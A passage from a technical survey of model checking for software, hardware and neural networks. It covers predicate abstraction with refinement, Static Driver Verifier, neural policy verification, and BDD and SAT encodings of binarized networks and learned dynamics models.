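2. **Replay the counterexample.** A solver looks for real values that follow this path. They would have to satisfy old = packets and then packets ≠ old, with no change in between. No such values exist, so the counterexample is spurious.
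3. **Find the cause.** The contradiction concerns whether `packets` and `old` are equal, which the abstraction does not record.
4. **Add a predicate.** The checker adds "packets = old" and starts again.

To build the new abstraction, the checker uses the solver to work out how each statement affects each predicate. If `packets = old` is true before `packets = packets + 1`, it must be false afterwards. If it is false before, it can become true (for example, if `packets` starts at 4 and `old` is 5) or stay false, so the abstraction allows both.

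The second check succeeds. If the program skips the `if` block, the two variables are equal and it leaves the loop with the lock held. If it enters the block, it releases the lock, the variables differ, and it repeats the loop, taking the lock again. Two 32-bit variables have 2^64 combinations of values, but four combinations of truth values at each line are enough for the proof.

In general, the replay gets stuck in some abstract state. Refinement has to split that state, separating the real states that the run can reach from those from which the path could continue. There may be many ways to do this, and the coarsest split gives the smallest new abstraction. Clarke and colleagues proved that finding the coarsest split is NP-hard, so they used a faster method that gives a good split but not necessarily the best one.

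Clarke and colleagues took their first predicates from the conditions in the program text. An earlier method by Kurshan either kept a variable completely or let it take any value, whereas a predicate such as x < y can keep a relation between two variables without keeping their values. Clarke's group tried their tool on a Fujitsu circuit design with about 500 latches, the elements that store its bits. Two versions of the BDD-based checker SMV could not handle the design, but the new tool found a subtle error in it after three refinements.

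### Windows device drivers

The method had its main success in software. Microsoft Research started the SLAM project in early 2000 to check automatically whether C programs use external libraries correctly (Ball, Cook and colleagues, 2004, *SLAM and Static Driver Verifier*). SLAM turns a C program into one whose only variables are predicates, checks that new program, and refines it when a counterexample is spurious. Ball and Rajamani stress in *The SLAM Project* that programmers do not have to annotate their code.

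Microsoft built SLAM into Static Driver Verifier, adding a model of the operating system and a set of rules for drivers. The tool shipped with the Windows 7 Driver Kit. *The Static Driver Verifier Research Platform* (Ball, Bounimova and colleagues, 2016) reports that fewer than 4% of the tool's alarms on real drivers were false.

Some false alarms remain because refinement does not always finish. The loop must end on a finite system, because every refinement splits at least one abstract state, but no algorithm can decide every question about C programs. *SLAM2* (Ball, Bounimova and colleagues, 2010) also reports that approximations that speed up the tool can prevent it from ruling out a counterexample, and that the tool can run out of time or memory.

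The method suited drivers because the relevant predicates were already in the program text. A rule about locks concerns only whether the lock is held. If correct behaviour later depends on that, the program must have some way to test it. In the example, the programmer tested it with `packets != old`, and the missing predicate is the negation of that condition.

### Language models that propose hardware abstractions

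Hardware designs also contain names and conditions that show what each part is for. *NeuroAbs* (Yan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to read them, find the parts that are irrelevant to the property being checked, and rewrite those parts so that their outputs can take any value. If the property concerns only a processor's ADD instruction, for example, the logic for subtraction is irrelevant.

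A solver then checks that each rewritten statement still allows everything the original allowed. If the abstraction produces a spurious counterexample, the tool restores the statements that caused it. So a bad suggestion can only waste time, as with Agentic-IC3. About 95% of the rewritten statements passed the solver's check, even though the language model was GPT-4o mini, a small one from 2024.

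The benefit depended on the checker. With AVR, which already has several abstraction methods of its own, the average proof time fell from 607 to 335 seconds. With rIC3, it fell only from 18.7 to 16.9 seconds. On a processor called Flute, bounded model checking reached an average depth of 225 steps instead of 129 in about six and a half hours. In representative cases, the language model's work took 5 to 11 minutes, which is short compared with the Flute run but far longer than the roughly two seconds saved with rIC3.

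### Solver queries about a neural policy

A neural policy is a neural controller that picks one action from a list in each state. *Neural Network Action Policy Verification via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Steinmetz and Hoffmann, 2022) extended predicate abstraction to such policies. In its setting, each action has an explicit condition for when it is possible and an explicit formula for its effect, and the network only chooses the action.

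In their example, x and y are whole numbers from 0 to 5, and the only predicate is x ≥ y. One action requires x ≥ y and subtracts 1 from x. The question is whether this action can make the predicate false:

x ≥ y ∧ x' = x − 1 ∧ y' = y ∧ ¬(x' ≥ y')

The values x = 1 and y = 1 satisfy the formula, so without a policy the abstraction must include this transition. With a policy, the network must also choose the action in that state. If the network has outputs n₁, n₂ and n₃, and n₂ corresponds to this action, the query also includes the constraints n₂ > n₁ and n₂ > n₃, plus a constraint for every unit in the network. If the network never chooses the action when x equals y, the abstraction no longer includes the transition.

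Each query contains one copy of the network, whereas bounded model checking needs a copy for each step. But there are many queries, and each ReLU unit still adds a choice between two cases. The general-purpose solver Z3 was too slow to be practical on its own, so Vinzent and colleagues let the integer variables take fractional values, which allowed them to use Marabou, a solver designed for ReLU networks. If Marabou finds no solution, there is no whole-number solution either. If it finds one with, say, x = 2.5, the algorithm tries again with x ≤ 2 and with x ≥ 3, and keeps splitting this way until it finds a whole-number solution or rules one out.

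The benchmarks were planning problems. In Racetrack, a car must not hit a wall. In Blocksworld, a policy must rearrange stacks of blocks without putting too many on the table. The 8-puzzle has forbidden tile positions, and in Transport a truck must not cross a bridge with too heavy a load. The networks had two hidden layers of 16, 32 or 64 units each. Each run had 12 hours and 4 GB of memory.

Vinzent and colleagues supplied the predicates by hand, in the form v ≥ c for a variable v and a number c, and added more step by step. In Blocksworld, the method proved every abstract start state safe once it had all the predicates except those about the cost of moves. In the 8-puzzle, it proved 4,839 of 4,900 abstract start states safe. In Racetrack, it proved none safe until the predicates distinguished every state, which left no abstraction.

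Explicit enumeration took less than a second for each Racetrack policy but ran out of memory on all the other problems. Bounded model checking found violations one to three steps long. Where it found no violation, it had checked at most six steps by the time limit, and zero steps for the largest 8-puzzle networks. The comparison somewhat favours predicate abstraction, because only that method received hand-picked predicates.

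The number of predicates had to be moderate. With too few, each abstract state covers a large region in which the network can behave in many ways, so the queries take a long time. With too many, the number of abstract states explodes. Between these extremes, checking the system with its policy was sometimes faster than checking it without one, because the policy never enters many of the states that the environment allows.

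### Finding the predicates automatically

Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues, in *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023), listed the need for hand-written predicates as one of the main limitations of predicate abstraction. Vinzent, Sharma and Hoffmann, in *Neural Policy Safety Verification via Predicate Abstraction* (2023), removed that need with counterexample-guided refinement that starts with no predicates.

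A policy introduces a new kind of spurious counterexample, in which the environment allows every step of the path but the network outputs a different action at some point. Suppose the path requires a move to the right, but the run has reached the state x = 3, y = 5, where the policy moves left. The same abstract state also contains x = 4, y = 5, where the policy moves right. The most successful version of the algorithm adds the predicate x < 4, which separates the two states.

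It then traces the new predicate back along the path by substitution. If the previous step added 1 to x, then x < 4 holds after that step exactly when x < 3 held before it, so x < 3 becomes a predicate too.

To replay a counterexample, the algorithm finds one run that the environment allows and evaluates the network on each state in that run, so it never needs a query with several copies of the network. It may reject a path that some other run could follow, but later rounds will find the other run, because every round splits at least one abstract state and the number of states is finite.

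The tests covered nine planning problems, excluding Racetrack, with three networks each. Within 12 hours per case, the algorithm proved 14 policies safe, found violations in six and left seven undecided. The general-purpose model checker nuXmv found the same six violations, sometimes much faster, but proved none of the policies safe. Its versions of IC3 and explicit predicate abstraction did not finish any case.

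The shortest proof took under nine seconds. The longest, for an 8-puzzle network with 64 units per layer, took almost 12 hours and used 128 predicates. Vinzent and colleagues put the practical limit at around 80 predicates, with some exceptions. They note that their predicates only approximate the boundary between regions where the network selects different actions, and that describing it precisely remains an open problem. Later in 2023, Vinzent, Wu and colleagues studied how to choose predicates for a particular policy in *Policy-Specific Abstraction Predicate Selection in Neural Policy Safety Verification*.

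### Splitting regions until the policy is uniform

Another approach starts with the network's output. Bacci and Parker (2020), in *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning*, studied policies whose state consists of real numbers. Each abstract state is a box, with a lower and an upper limit for every variable. For each action, they added a final layer to the network whose output is negative where the policy chooses that action and positive where it does not. They then computed bounds on this output over the whole box:

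- If the upper bound is below zero, the policy chooses the action everywhere in the box.
- If the lower bound is above zero, it never chooses the action there.
- If zero lies between the bounds, the algorithm cuts the box in half along its longest side and examines both halves.

When the policy is constant across a box, interval arithmetic gives another box containing every possible next state. The policies had a fault that executed an action twice with probability 0.2, so the result was an upper bound on the probability of failure.

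The abstraction for a pendulum, which has only two state variables, had about 160,000 states, and 225,000 after 50 rounds of refinement. The abstraction for a pole balanced on a cart, which has four state variables, needed up to 75,000 states. The computations took about 50 minutes for the pendulum and 30 minutes for the cart and pole, and covered only seven time steps.

Some policies choose actions at random, with probabilities that change continuously from state to state, so there may be no region where behaviour is exactly uniform. To handle such policies, Bacci and Parker (2022), in *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, split a region until each action's probability varied by less than a chosen amount. They sampled 1,000 points in the region to decide where to split it, and used an optimisation solver to obtain guaranteed bounds. The abstractions had 411 to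 24,184 states and took 1 to 176 minutes, for at most 20 time steps.

The shape of the regions mattered as well as their number. For a bouncing ball with a large set of starting positions, one abstraction made of boxes had 7,796 states and could show only that the probability of failure was at most 0.63. With the same settings, an abstraction made of octagons, which can also have diagonal sides, had 6,273 states and showed that failure was impossible within 20 steps.

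### Predicates for a learned dynamics model

All these policy methods rely on an environment with explicit rules. A neural dynamics model replaces those rules with a network, and its state may be a list of learned numbers with no assigned meaning. It is then unclear even how to state the property to be verified. One option is to train a classifier to recognise bad states from these numbers. Its threshold supplies a first predicate, but any proof then also depends on the classifier being right.

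Refinement can sometimes find the remaining predicates even if the variables have no meaning. Suppose a model stores the three-bit counter as a point on a circle of radius 1, with the value k at an angle of 45k degrees. Advancing by 2 then turns the point by 90 degrees:

z₁' = −z₂, z₂' = z₁

Neither coordinate directly gives the lowest bit. The bad value 7 lies at about (0.7, −0.7), which suggests the predicates z₁ ≥ 0.5 and z₂ ≤ −0.5. Tracing them back through the update adds z₁ ≤ −0.5, and tracing that back adds z₂ ≥ 0.5. These four predicates are enough for a proof. Exactly one coordinate has magnitude at least 0.5 when the value is even, and both do when it is odd. The update is a quarter turn, which swaps the two magnitudes, so an even value never becomes odd.

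This works because the update is a short formula. If a network f computes the next state, the same substitution turns z₁ ≥ 0.5 into f₁(z, a) ≥ 0.5, a predicate that can contain nearly the whole network. Going back another step puts one copy of the network inside another. The predicates then grow as large as the unrolled formulas that policy predicate abstraction avoids.

A ReLU network has conditions of its own, since each unit tests whether a weighted sum is positive. But a network with 500 units has 500 of them, far more than the 80 or so predicates that Vinzent and colleagues could usually handle. Unlike with a programmer's conditions, it is also not clear from them which ones matter for a property.

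Region splitting does not need named predicates, because it only requires bounds on the network's output. Adams and colleagues refined their grid for dynamics models in a similar way. But the regions still multiply as the number of variables grows, and a learned state often has many more than the four variables of the cart and pole.

One can also fix the abstract states before training. *Learning on Abstract Domains* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) did this for policies by dividing each variable's range into intervals and giving the network the intervals instead of the exact values. The policy therefore chooses the same action for all states in the same intervals, and an ordinary model checker can verify the result. Finer intervals improved the policies' performance but slowed verification. A dynamics model trained this way would have its predicates from the start but would have to make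 useful predictions from coarse information.

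## From 2019: encoding neural networks as decision diagrams

Some neural dynamics models already store part of their state as discrete variables. The best-known belong to the Dreamer agents, which learn to act by practising inside a learned world model. Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues (2020), in *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models*, gave the second version, DreamerV2, a latent state that consists of categorical variables. "Latent" means that the network learns its own code for the situation instead of storing the image. *DreamingV2* (2022), which uses a similar format, has 32 variables with 32 possible values each. The number of latent states is therefore

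32^32 = 2^160 ≈ 1.5 × 10^48.

In the early 1990s, BDD-based checkers handled a pipeline with about 10^120 states. The number of latent states alone therefore does not make a learned dynamics model impossible to check. The obstacle must be the transition relation or the sets of states that a search builds from it.

The 160 bits are only part of the state, however. DreamerV2 also has a recurrent state h, a vector of real numbers that carries information from earlier steps. With z for the categorical variables and a for the action, one step is

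h' = f(h, z, a), then z' drawn from p(z' | h').

Two runs can reach the same z with different values of h and then continue differently, so z alone does not define a transition system. DreamerV3 still combines a deterministic recurrent state with discrete categorical variables, according to *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026). The random draw is also a problem because DreamerV2 uses a softmax, which gives every value a probability above zero, so any z can technically follow any other. A checker would have to ignore unlikely values, take only the most likely one, or compute probabilities as Adams and colleagues did.

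The computational resources that the transition relation requires are easier to see in a simpler model whose state consists only of bits and whose network is binarized. Say and Sanner used such networks as dynamics models for planning.

### One binarized neuron

A binarized neuron multiplies each input by its weight, adds the results and compares the sum with a threshold t. Inputs and weights are all +1 or −1, so each product is +1 if the input agrees with its weight and −1 if it does not. If a of the n inputs agree, the sum is a − (n − a) = 2a − n, and the neuron outputs +1 when

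a ≥ (n + t) / 2.

Rounding the right-hand side up gives a whole number k, so the neuron computes the cardinality constraint "at least k of these n literals are true". The literal for an input is the variable itself if the weight is +1 and its negation if the weight is −1. Binarized networks usually also rescale and shift the sum before the comparison. This changes k, and if the scale is negative, the constraint counts false literals instead of true ones.

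Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *BDD4BNN*, built the BDD of such a constraint directly. Each node stands for a pair of numbers, how many literals have been true so far and how many have been false. The diagram reaches the leaf 1 as soon as k literals are true and the leaf 0 as soon as n − k + 1 are false. This leaves k possible values for the first number and n − k + 1 for the second, so the diagram has

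k (n − k + 1)

decision nodes, whatever the variable order. For "at least two of A, B and ¬C" that is four nodes. A neuron with 64 inputs and k = 32 needs 1,056.

Plain clauses are far less compact here. Stating that at least 32 of 64 literals are true takes one clause for every choice of 33 literals, or about 1.8 × 10^18 clauses. *Pseudo-Boolean Constraints from a Knowledge Representation Perspective* (Le Berre, Marquis et al., 2018) notes that extra variables avoid this growth. SAT encodings of binarized networks use such variables, but IC3 normally writes its invariants as clauses over the existing state variables, so an invariant of this form would be a bad case for it.

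### Arbitrary weights

Most networks have real-valued weights. If the inputs are still bits and the output is still a comparison with a threshold, the neuron computes a threshold function:

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ ≥ t.

The BDD now has to keep track of a weighted sum instead of a count. With n inputs there can be 2^n different sums, while a count has only n + 1 possible values.

A neuron with complicated weights can still compute a simple function. *On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks* (Shi, Shih and colleagues, 2020) gives the example 1.15A + 0.95B − 1.05C ≥ 0.52. This is true exactly when at least two of A, B and ¬C are true, so it has the same four-node diagram as the binarized neuron.

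Some threshold functions, though, need large diagrams under every variable order. *On the Size of Ordered Binary Decision Diagrams Representing Threshold Functions* (Hosaka, Takenaga and Yajima, 1994) constructs a family of them. Its n = k² inputs are arranged in a square. Each weight, written in binary, has exactly two 1s, one marking the input's row and one marking its column. The threshold is half the sum of all the weights.

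The proof has three steps:

1. Read the inputs in any order until half the rows or half the columns have appeared. Suppose it is the rows. Take one input from each of these k/2 rows. Switching different subsets of them on gives 2^(k/2) different partial sums, because each row has its own binary digit.
2. For each of these partial sums, there is a way to set the remaining inputs so that the total is exactly the threshold.
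3. Take two different partial sums. The completion that brings the larger one exactly to the threshold leaves the smaller one below it. The two partial sums therefore lead to different outputs and need different nodes.

The diagram thus has at least 2^(√n/2) nodes. This bound grows faster than any polynomial, but it is only 16 nodes for 64 inputs and 65,536 for 1,024 inputs. It reaches 10^15 at 10,000 inputs. Takenaga, Nouzoe and Yajima (1996), in *Size and Variable Ordering of OBDDs Representing Threshold Functions*, later raised the exponent from about √n to almost n. They also showed that ranking the inputs by weight is not enough to find a good variable order.

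*A Lower Bound on DNNF Encodings of Pseudo-Boolean Constraints* (de Colnet, 2021) proves a similar bound for DNNF circuits, a more general type of diagram that can be exponentially smaller than BDDs. The proof uses the same kind of weights as Hosaka's, with a different threshold. These weights need 64 bits for 1,024 inputs, and nothing suggests that training would produce them, so these bounds concern the worst case.

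If the weights are small whole numbers, the diagram's size has a useful upper bound. At any point in the variable order, the earlier inputs affect the output only through how much of the threshold remains. Let W be the sum of the absolute values of the weights and the threshold. The remaining threshold has at most about 2W possible values, so a diagram over n inputs has at most on the order of nW nodes. An algorithm with this bound is called pseudo-polynomial because W grows tenfold with each decimal digit of precision.

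Shi and colleagues measured this growth on single 256-input neurons trained to tell a handwritten 0 from a 1. The neurons were about 97.8% accurate with one digit of precision and 98.6% with two. The diagrams grew exponentially with the number of digits, and at five digits all ten attempts ran out of memory. For this task, low precision made the neuron much easier to represent and only slightly less accurate.

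*A New Look at BDDs for Pseudo-Boolean Constraints* (Abío, Nieuwenhuis and colleagues, 2014) handles large weights in SAT encodings by splitting each weight into powers of two. For example, 9x becomes 8x₁ + 1x₂, where x₁ and x₂ must both equal x. If the variable order puts the copies with the smallest weights first, the BDD only has to store a carry, as in addition by hand, and its size is polynomial. But the BDD treats the copies as independent variables, and separate clauses make them equal. A checker that needs one BDD over the original variables would have to merge the copies. The result would be the BDD of the original function, which is exponentially large for Hosaka's weights.

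### A whole layer

A binarized neuron has a small BDD, but a layer contains many neurons that share the same inputs. The layer's transition relation must encode how all the outputs jointly depend on those inputs.

Suppose a layer has 64 inputs and m neurons, and the variable order puts the inputs before the outputs. Halfway through the inputs, each neuron's partial count has 33 possible values, from 0 to 32. A diagram that tracks all the neurons may have to distinguish up to 33^m combinations. The first 32 inputs have only 2^32 settings, so that level never has more than 2^32 nodes.

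| Neurons in the layer | Combinations of partial counts | Settings of the first 32 inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33 | 4.3 × 10^9 |
| 3 | 35,937 | 4.3 × 10^9 |
| 6 | 1.3 × 10^9 | 4.3 × 10^9 |
| 7 | 4.3 × 10^10 | 4.3 × 10^9 |

With seven neurons in a layer, counting no longer gives a better bound than listing every setting of half the inputs. Layers in practical networks are usually much wider.

The diagram may still be small. If two neurons have the same weights on the first 32 inputs, their partial counts are always equal, so the pair needs only 33 combinations instead of 1,089. Many combinations may also lead to the same outputs, because the exact count no longer matters once a neuron has reached its k.

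Le Berre and colleagues show that some conjunctions of cardinality constraints have no BDD of polynomial size. Clauses are cardinality constraints with k = 1. However, these constraints may leave out variables, while a fully connected binarized neuron gives every input a weight of +1 or −1, so the result does not determine how large the diagram of a trained layer is.

In circuits, interleaving the current-state and next-state variables allows a small diagram to encode that variables keep their values, but this ordering does not obviously help here. If an output variable comes before some of the inputs it depends on, the diagram has to track its value until all those inputs have been read and the value can be checked. Most outputs need tracking only briefly in a circuit where each depends on a few nearby inputs, but in a fully connected layer each output may need tracking until the last input.

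### Compilers for classifiers

Between 2019 and 2021, researchers built several programs that compile whole networks into decision diagrams. They wanted to explain and check image classifiers, but their measurements also show how large the diagrams become.

The 2019 compiler by Shih, Darwiche and Choi learned the diagram by querying the network. *An Automata-Theoretic Approach to Synthesizing Binarized Neural Networks* (2023) describes how it used a SAT solver to check whether its current diagram agreed with the network. If the two disagreed on some input, the compiler used that input to correct the diagram. According to Zhang and colleagues, a final diagram of N nodes takes N solver queries and more than 6N² evaluations of individual inputs. A modest diagram of 1,000 nodes therefore takes 1,000 queries and more than six million evaluations. The method took 403 seconds for a network with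 64 inputs, five hidden neurons and two outputs, even though it covered only inputs that differed from a given one in at most six places.

Shi and colleagues instead compiled each neuron separately and joined the results. They used sentential decision diagrams (SDDs), a generalisation of BDDs that can be exponentially smaller. Their networks distinguished pairs of handwritten digits in images of 16 × 16 black or white pixels. There are 2^256 such images, but a network that separated 0 from 1 with 98.74% accuracy had an SDD of 5,900 nodes.

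That network was convolutional. A 3 × 3 filter turned the image into a 7 × 7 grid of bits, a 2 × 2 filter reduced this to a 3 × 3 grid, and a single neuron took those nine bits as input. Each of the nine depended on a patch of 25 pixels, and neighbouring patches overlapped by only one row or column. Very little information therefore passed between distant parts of the image, which is the condition under which BDDs for circuits stay small.

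Diagram size also varied between networks of the same design. Shi and colleagues trained two networks to tell the digits 1 and 2 apart, changing only the random starting weights. One had an SDD of 1,298 nodes and an accuracy of 98.18%, and the other had an SDD of 203 nodes and an accuracy of 96.93%. The diagrams let them average over all 2^256 possible images, which showed that the network with the smaller diagram was much easier to fool. It took an average of 3.62 changed pixels to change its answer, compared with 11.77 for the other network.

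### BDD4BNN

BDD4BNN, the tool by Zhang and colleagues, works on fully connected binarized networks. It builds a BDD for every neuron in a layer, combines these BDDs in pairs with "and", and then joins each layer to the next. To save memory, it restricts a layer's inputs to those the previous layer can produce. Each run had a limit of eight hours on a machine with 128 GB of memory.

The tool first had to cover every possible input. The table lists the number of neurons in each layer, starting with the inputs.

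| Network | Possible inputs | BDD nodes | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9–20–10 | 512 | 288 | about 0 s |
| 16–32–10 | 65,536 | 18,864 | 0.78 s |
| 16–64–32–10 | 65,536 | 17,636 | 28 s |
| 36–15–10–10 | 6.9 × 10^10 | 152,830,875 | 3 hours |
| 64–10–10 | 1.8 × 10^19 | – | more than 8 hours |

The last network has a single hidden layer of ten neurons, already too many for counting partial sums to give a useful bound. A timeout does not prove that the BDD must be large, since another variable order or a better algorithm might succeed. But these networks are tiny, and the 64 input bits are far fewer than the 160 bits of a Dreamer latent state.

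Zhang and colleagues then limited the inputs to images that differ from a given one in at most r pixels. With this restriction, the tool handled networks with up to 784 inputs, four hidden layers and 200 hidden neurons. It finished every case for r up to 4, but 75 of 80 cases for r = 5 and 48 of 80 for r = 6.

The restriction removes almost all of the input space. There are about 10^236 black-and-white images of 784 pixels, but only 3.2 × 10^14 of them differ from a given image in at most six pixels. The next table compares the number of images in each region with the average number of BDD nodes, for a network with one hidden layer of 100 neurons and another with hidden layers of 30, 50, 50 and 50 neurons.

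| r | Images (100 pixels) | BDD nodes (100–100–10) | Images (784 pixels) | BDD nodes (784–30–50–50–50–10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5,051 | 5,295 | 307,721 | 3,128 |
| 3 | 166,751 | 106,754 | 8.0 × 10^7 | 22,120 |
| 4 | 4,087,976 | 1,575,722 | 1.6 × 10^10 | 86,413 |
| 5 | 79,375,496 | 16,163,078 | 2.5 × 10^12 | 556,774 |
| 6 | 1.3 × 10^9 | out of memory | 3.2 × 10^14 | 2,881,468 |

For the network with 100 inputs, the BDDs were hardly smaller than a list of the images. At r = 5 they had about a fifth as many nodes as there were images, and one of the ten cases timed out. For the larger network at r = 6, there were about a hundred million times fewer nodes than images.

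The difference probably comes from how many neurons can change their output within the region. Changing r pixels changes a neuron's count by at most r. If the original image's count is more than r away from k, the neuron's output stays the same throughout the region and adds nothing to the diagram. With 784 inputs, the counts vary more from neuron to neuron, so more are likely to be far from k. The first hidden layer also has 30 neurons instead of 100. Zhang and colleagues also identified the number of neurons per layer as the probable main factor, and found that adding layers had no consistent effect.

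In 2023, *An Automata-Theoretic Approach to Synthesizing Binarized Neural Networks* still cited the 2019 compiler and BDD4BNN as the BDD line of work on binarized neural networks. The largest network that BDD4BNN handled had only about 47,000 weights, while DreamerV2's world model has 20 million parameters, including those that process images. The world model also has real-valued weights and smooth activations, so BDD4BNN's encoding does not apply to it.

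### From one forward pass to reachability

These compilers represent a single forward pass, from an image to a label. A reachability search must compute the successors of a whole set of states at every step. BDD4BNN already contains the operation this requires, because it computes which outputs a layer can produce from a given set of inputs. For a dynamics model with d layers, k steps of the search would require d × k of these computations.

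The set of patterns a narrow layer produces can be easy to store. A layer with ten binary neurons has at most 1,024 output patterns, even if it has 64 inputs. Computing the set is difficult because the checker first has to combine the set of inputs with the constraints of all ten neurons.

For circuits, a partitioned transition relation often made this step manageable, because the checker could remove many variables early. In a fully connected binarized layer, every neuron whose output is not constant depends on every input. The inputs all count equally, so if one could never affect the output, none could. The checker therefore cannot remove any input until it has processed the last neuron.

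For the same reason, a single layer of this kind cannot copy a bit from one step to the next. Circuits do this constantly, for example when a register keeps its value. Connections that skip a layer, or weights that may be zero, would make copying possible and let the checker remove variables earlier.

One could store each set of states as a list of cardinality constraints instead of a BDD. Adding constraints to such a list is easy, but computing an image also requires removing the current-state variables. Le Berre and colleagues proved that no algorithm can always do this in polynomial time unless P = NP. Removing all the variables from a list leaves "true" if the constraints can all hold together and "false" otherwise, so a polynomial-time removal algorithm would also solve SAT in polynomial time.

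The input regions are another problem, because Zhang and colleagues chose regions around a single image, whereas in a reachability search the dynamics determine which states the checker has to cover. The reachable set might stay small or have a regular shape, as it did in McMillan's token ring, but a small BDD for one forward pass does not guarantee this, just as a small transition relation did not for the circuit that rotates a number.

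A BDD also provides more information than a safety check needs, since safety depends only on whether any bad state is reachable. Zhang and colleagues used theirs to count the misclassified images in a region, 5 to 1,340 times faster than a tool that estimated the number with a SAT-based method. In their comparison, building the BDD takes most of the time, and later queries are quick. A SAT encoding of a binarized network takes only polynomial time to build, but solving it is the hard step.

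## 2018–2026: unrolling learned models and neural controllers in a solver

How long a SAT solver needs for a binarized network is a matter for experiment, especially when the formula contains a copy of the network for every time step. Say and Sanner ran that experiment on learned transition models. Their planner solves

I(s₀) ∧ T(s₀, a₀, s₁) ∧ … ∧ T(sₖ₋₁, aₖ₋₁, sₖ) ∧ goal(sₖ)

where T is the trained network. This is the formula of bounded model checking with a goal in place of the bad state, so their run times also give an idea of how hard it would be to check such a model for safety.

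### Clauses for one neuron

A binarized neuron outputs 1 exactly when at least p of its n literals are true. Say and Sanner add variables cᵢ, where cᵢ is true if at least i of the literals are. The clauses that define these variables encode a sorting network, which sorts small groups of literals and then merges them. Two more clauses make the neuron's output equal to cₚ. The encoding needs on the order of n(log₂ k)² variables and clauses, where k is the smallest power of 2 above p, compared with n·p for their previous encoding.

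The new encoding also reduces how much the solver has to guess. After each guess, a SAT solver applies unit propagation: if all literals but one in a clause are false, the last one must be true. Say and Sanner proved that with this encoding, unit propagation is enough to derive the obvious conclusions about a neuron. For "at least two of A, B and ¬C", it derives that the output is 1 as soon as A and B are true. It also works backwards, so if the output is 1 and A is false, it derives that B is true and C is false.

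Once the solver has assigned the current state and the action, unit propagation computes the next state layer by layer. The first state is given, so the actions determine the entire run. The previous encoding lacked this property and was slower on all 27 test problems.

### Planning in four learned domains

Say and Sanner collected 200,000 recorded steps for each version of each domain and used nine tenths of them for training. They chose the smallest candidate network with a test error below 3%. In Navigation, an agent crosses a maze. In Inventory, a shop orders stock to meet a repeating pattern of demand. In System Administrator, the planner keeps a group of computers running with as few reboots as possible. Cellda is the maze game with a key, a door and an enemy.

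They compared MaxHS, a SAT-based optimiser, with binary linear programming, which describes each neuron by two inequalities. If v is the neuron's output, then at least p·v literals are true and at least (n − p + 1)(1 − v) are false. The table gives the time to find the best plan and prove that no better one exists, with a limit of one hour.

| Domain | Neurons per layer | Test error | Steps | SAT (s) | Linear programming (s) |
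|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation, 3 × 3 | 13–36–36–9 | 0% | 4–6 | 3–9 | 1–18 |
| Navigation, 4 × 4 | 20–96–96–16 | 0% | 5–7 | 83–303 | 108–455 |
| Navigation, 5 × 5 | 29–128–128–25 | 0% | 8–10 | 753–2,139 | no plan found |
| Inventory, short cycle | 7–96–96–5 | 0.02% | 5–7 | 27–40 | under 1 |
| Inventory, long cycle | 8–128–128–5 | 0.34% | 6–8 | 63–87 | under 1 |
| Administrator, 4 computers | 16–128–128–12 | 2.97% | 2–4 | 24–1,562 | 38 for 2 steps, then over an hour |
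| Administrator, 5 computers | 20–128–128–128–15 | 0.98% | 2–4 | 359 for 2 steps, then over an hour | no plan found |
| Cellda, two enemies | 12–128–128–4 | 0.65% | 8–12 | 145–576 | 41–544 |

The SAT method found plans for all 27 problems and proved 25 of them optimal. Linear programming found 20 plans and proved 19 optimal. Linear programming was usually faster on problems that took less than about 100 seconds, while SAT did better on the hard ones. The optimality proofs matter most for model checking, because proving a plan optimal requires showing that no better run reaches the goal, which is much like showing that no run reaches a bad state.

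However, all these problems are small enough to solve by enumeration, without a solver. The 5 × 5 maze has only 25 positions. With five computers and three steps, the planner makes 15 yes-or-no decisions about reboots, so there are at most 32,768 action sequences. Trying them all would take fewer than 100,000 evaluations of the network, yet MaxHS could not prove its plan optimal within an hour. Unrolling can help only when there are too many states and action sequences to list, and these experiments did not test such a case.

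Formula size does not explain which problems were hard. The 12-step Cellda problem contains 3,120 neuron copies and took 522 seconds, while the three-step problem with five computers contains only 1,197. *Planning with Learned Binarized Neural Networks Benchmarks for MaxSAT Evaluation 2021* (Say, Sanner and colleagues, 2021), a later description of the same problems, lists 256 neurons per hidden layer for Cellda instead of 128, which would make the contrast greater. It also notes that finding any valid plan in such a model is NP-complete.

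Some plans worked in the learned model but failed in the real domain. Say and Sanner ran each plan in a simulator, and if it failed, they added a clause to exclude it and solved the formula again. Five problems needed such clauses. On the problem with four computers and three steps, at least six plans failed before time ran out, and the network learned for it also had the highest test error. A counterexample to safety can be replayed in a simulator in the same way, but a proof of safety can't, because it doesn't produce a run.

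### Counting shared inputs once

An earlier method makes the encoding of a whole layer smaller. In *Verification of Binarized Neural Networks via Inter-Neuron Factoring* (2017), Cheng, Nührenberg and colleagues translated binarized image classifiers into circuits and then into SAT. They noticed that neurons with the same weights on some inputs repeat part of the count. If ten neurons have the same weights on 30 inputs, the circuit can count those inputs once instead of ten times.

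Finding the best groups to share is NP-hard, so Cheng and colleagues used a fast greedy search. The savings are also limited. If the weights were random, two neurons would have the same weights on about half their inputs, but a given group of five would have the same weights on only about a sixteenth.

Sharing still halved the solving time in most cases. For a traffic-sign network with 2,352 inputs and three hidden layers of 1,000 neurons, the solver ran out of memory with the plain encoding but finished in less than ten minutes with the shared one. But in all these cases the solver's task was to find an input with the unwanted behaviour, and such an input existed. Only two of the 13 queries ended in a proof that there was none. Sharing reduced the time for one proof from 125 to 60 seconds and increased it for the other from 31 to 41 minutes.

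These queries cover a single pass through the network. In an unrolled formula, all copies of the network have the same weights, so the solver could share counts the same way at every step.

### From counts to case splits

Most trained networks have real-valued weights, and many use ReLU units. For a unit y = max(0, x), the solver has to choose between two linear cases:

- **Active:** x ≥ 0 and y = x.
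- **Inactive:** x ≤ 0 and y = 0.

Once the solver has chosen a case for every unit, only linear constraints remain, which linear programming can check quickly. Together, k copies of a network with r units have up to 2^(kr) combinations of cases. An SMT solver avoids most of them by choosing one case at a time and abandoning a branch as soon as its linear constraints conflict. It can also calculate bounds on x in advance. If x cannot be negative for any permitted input, the unit is always active and needs no split.

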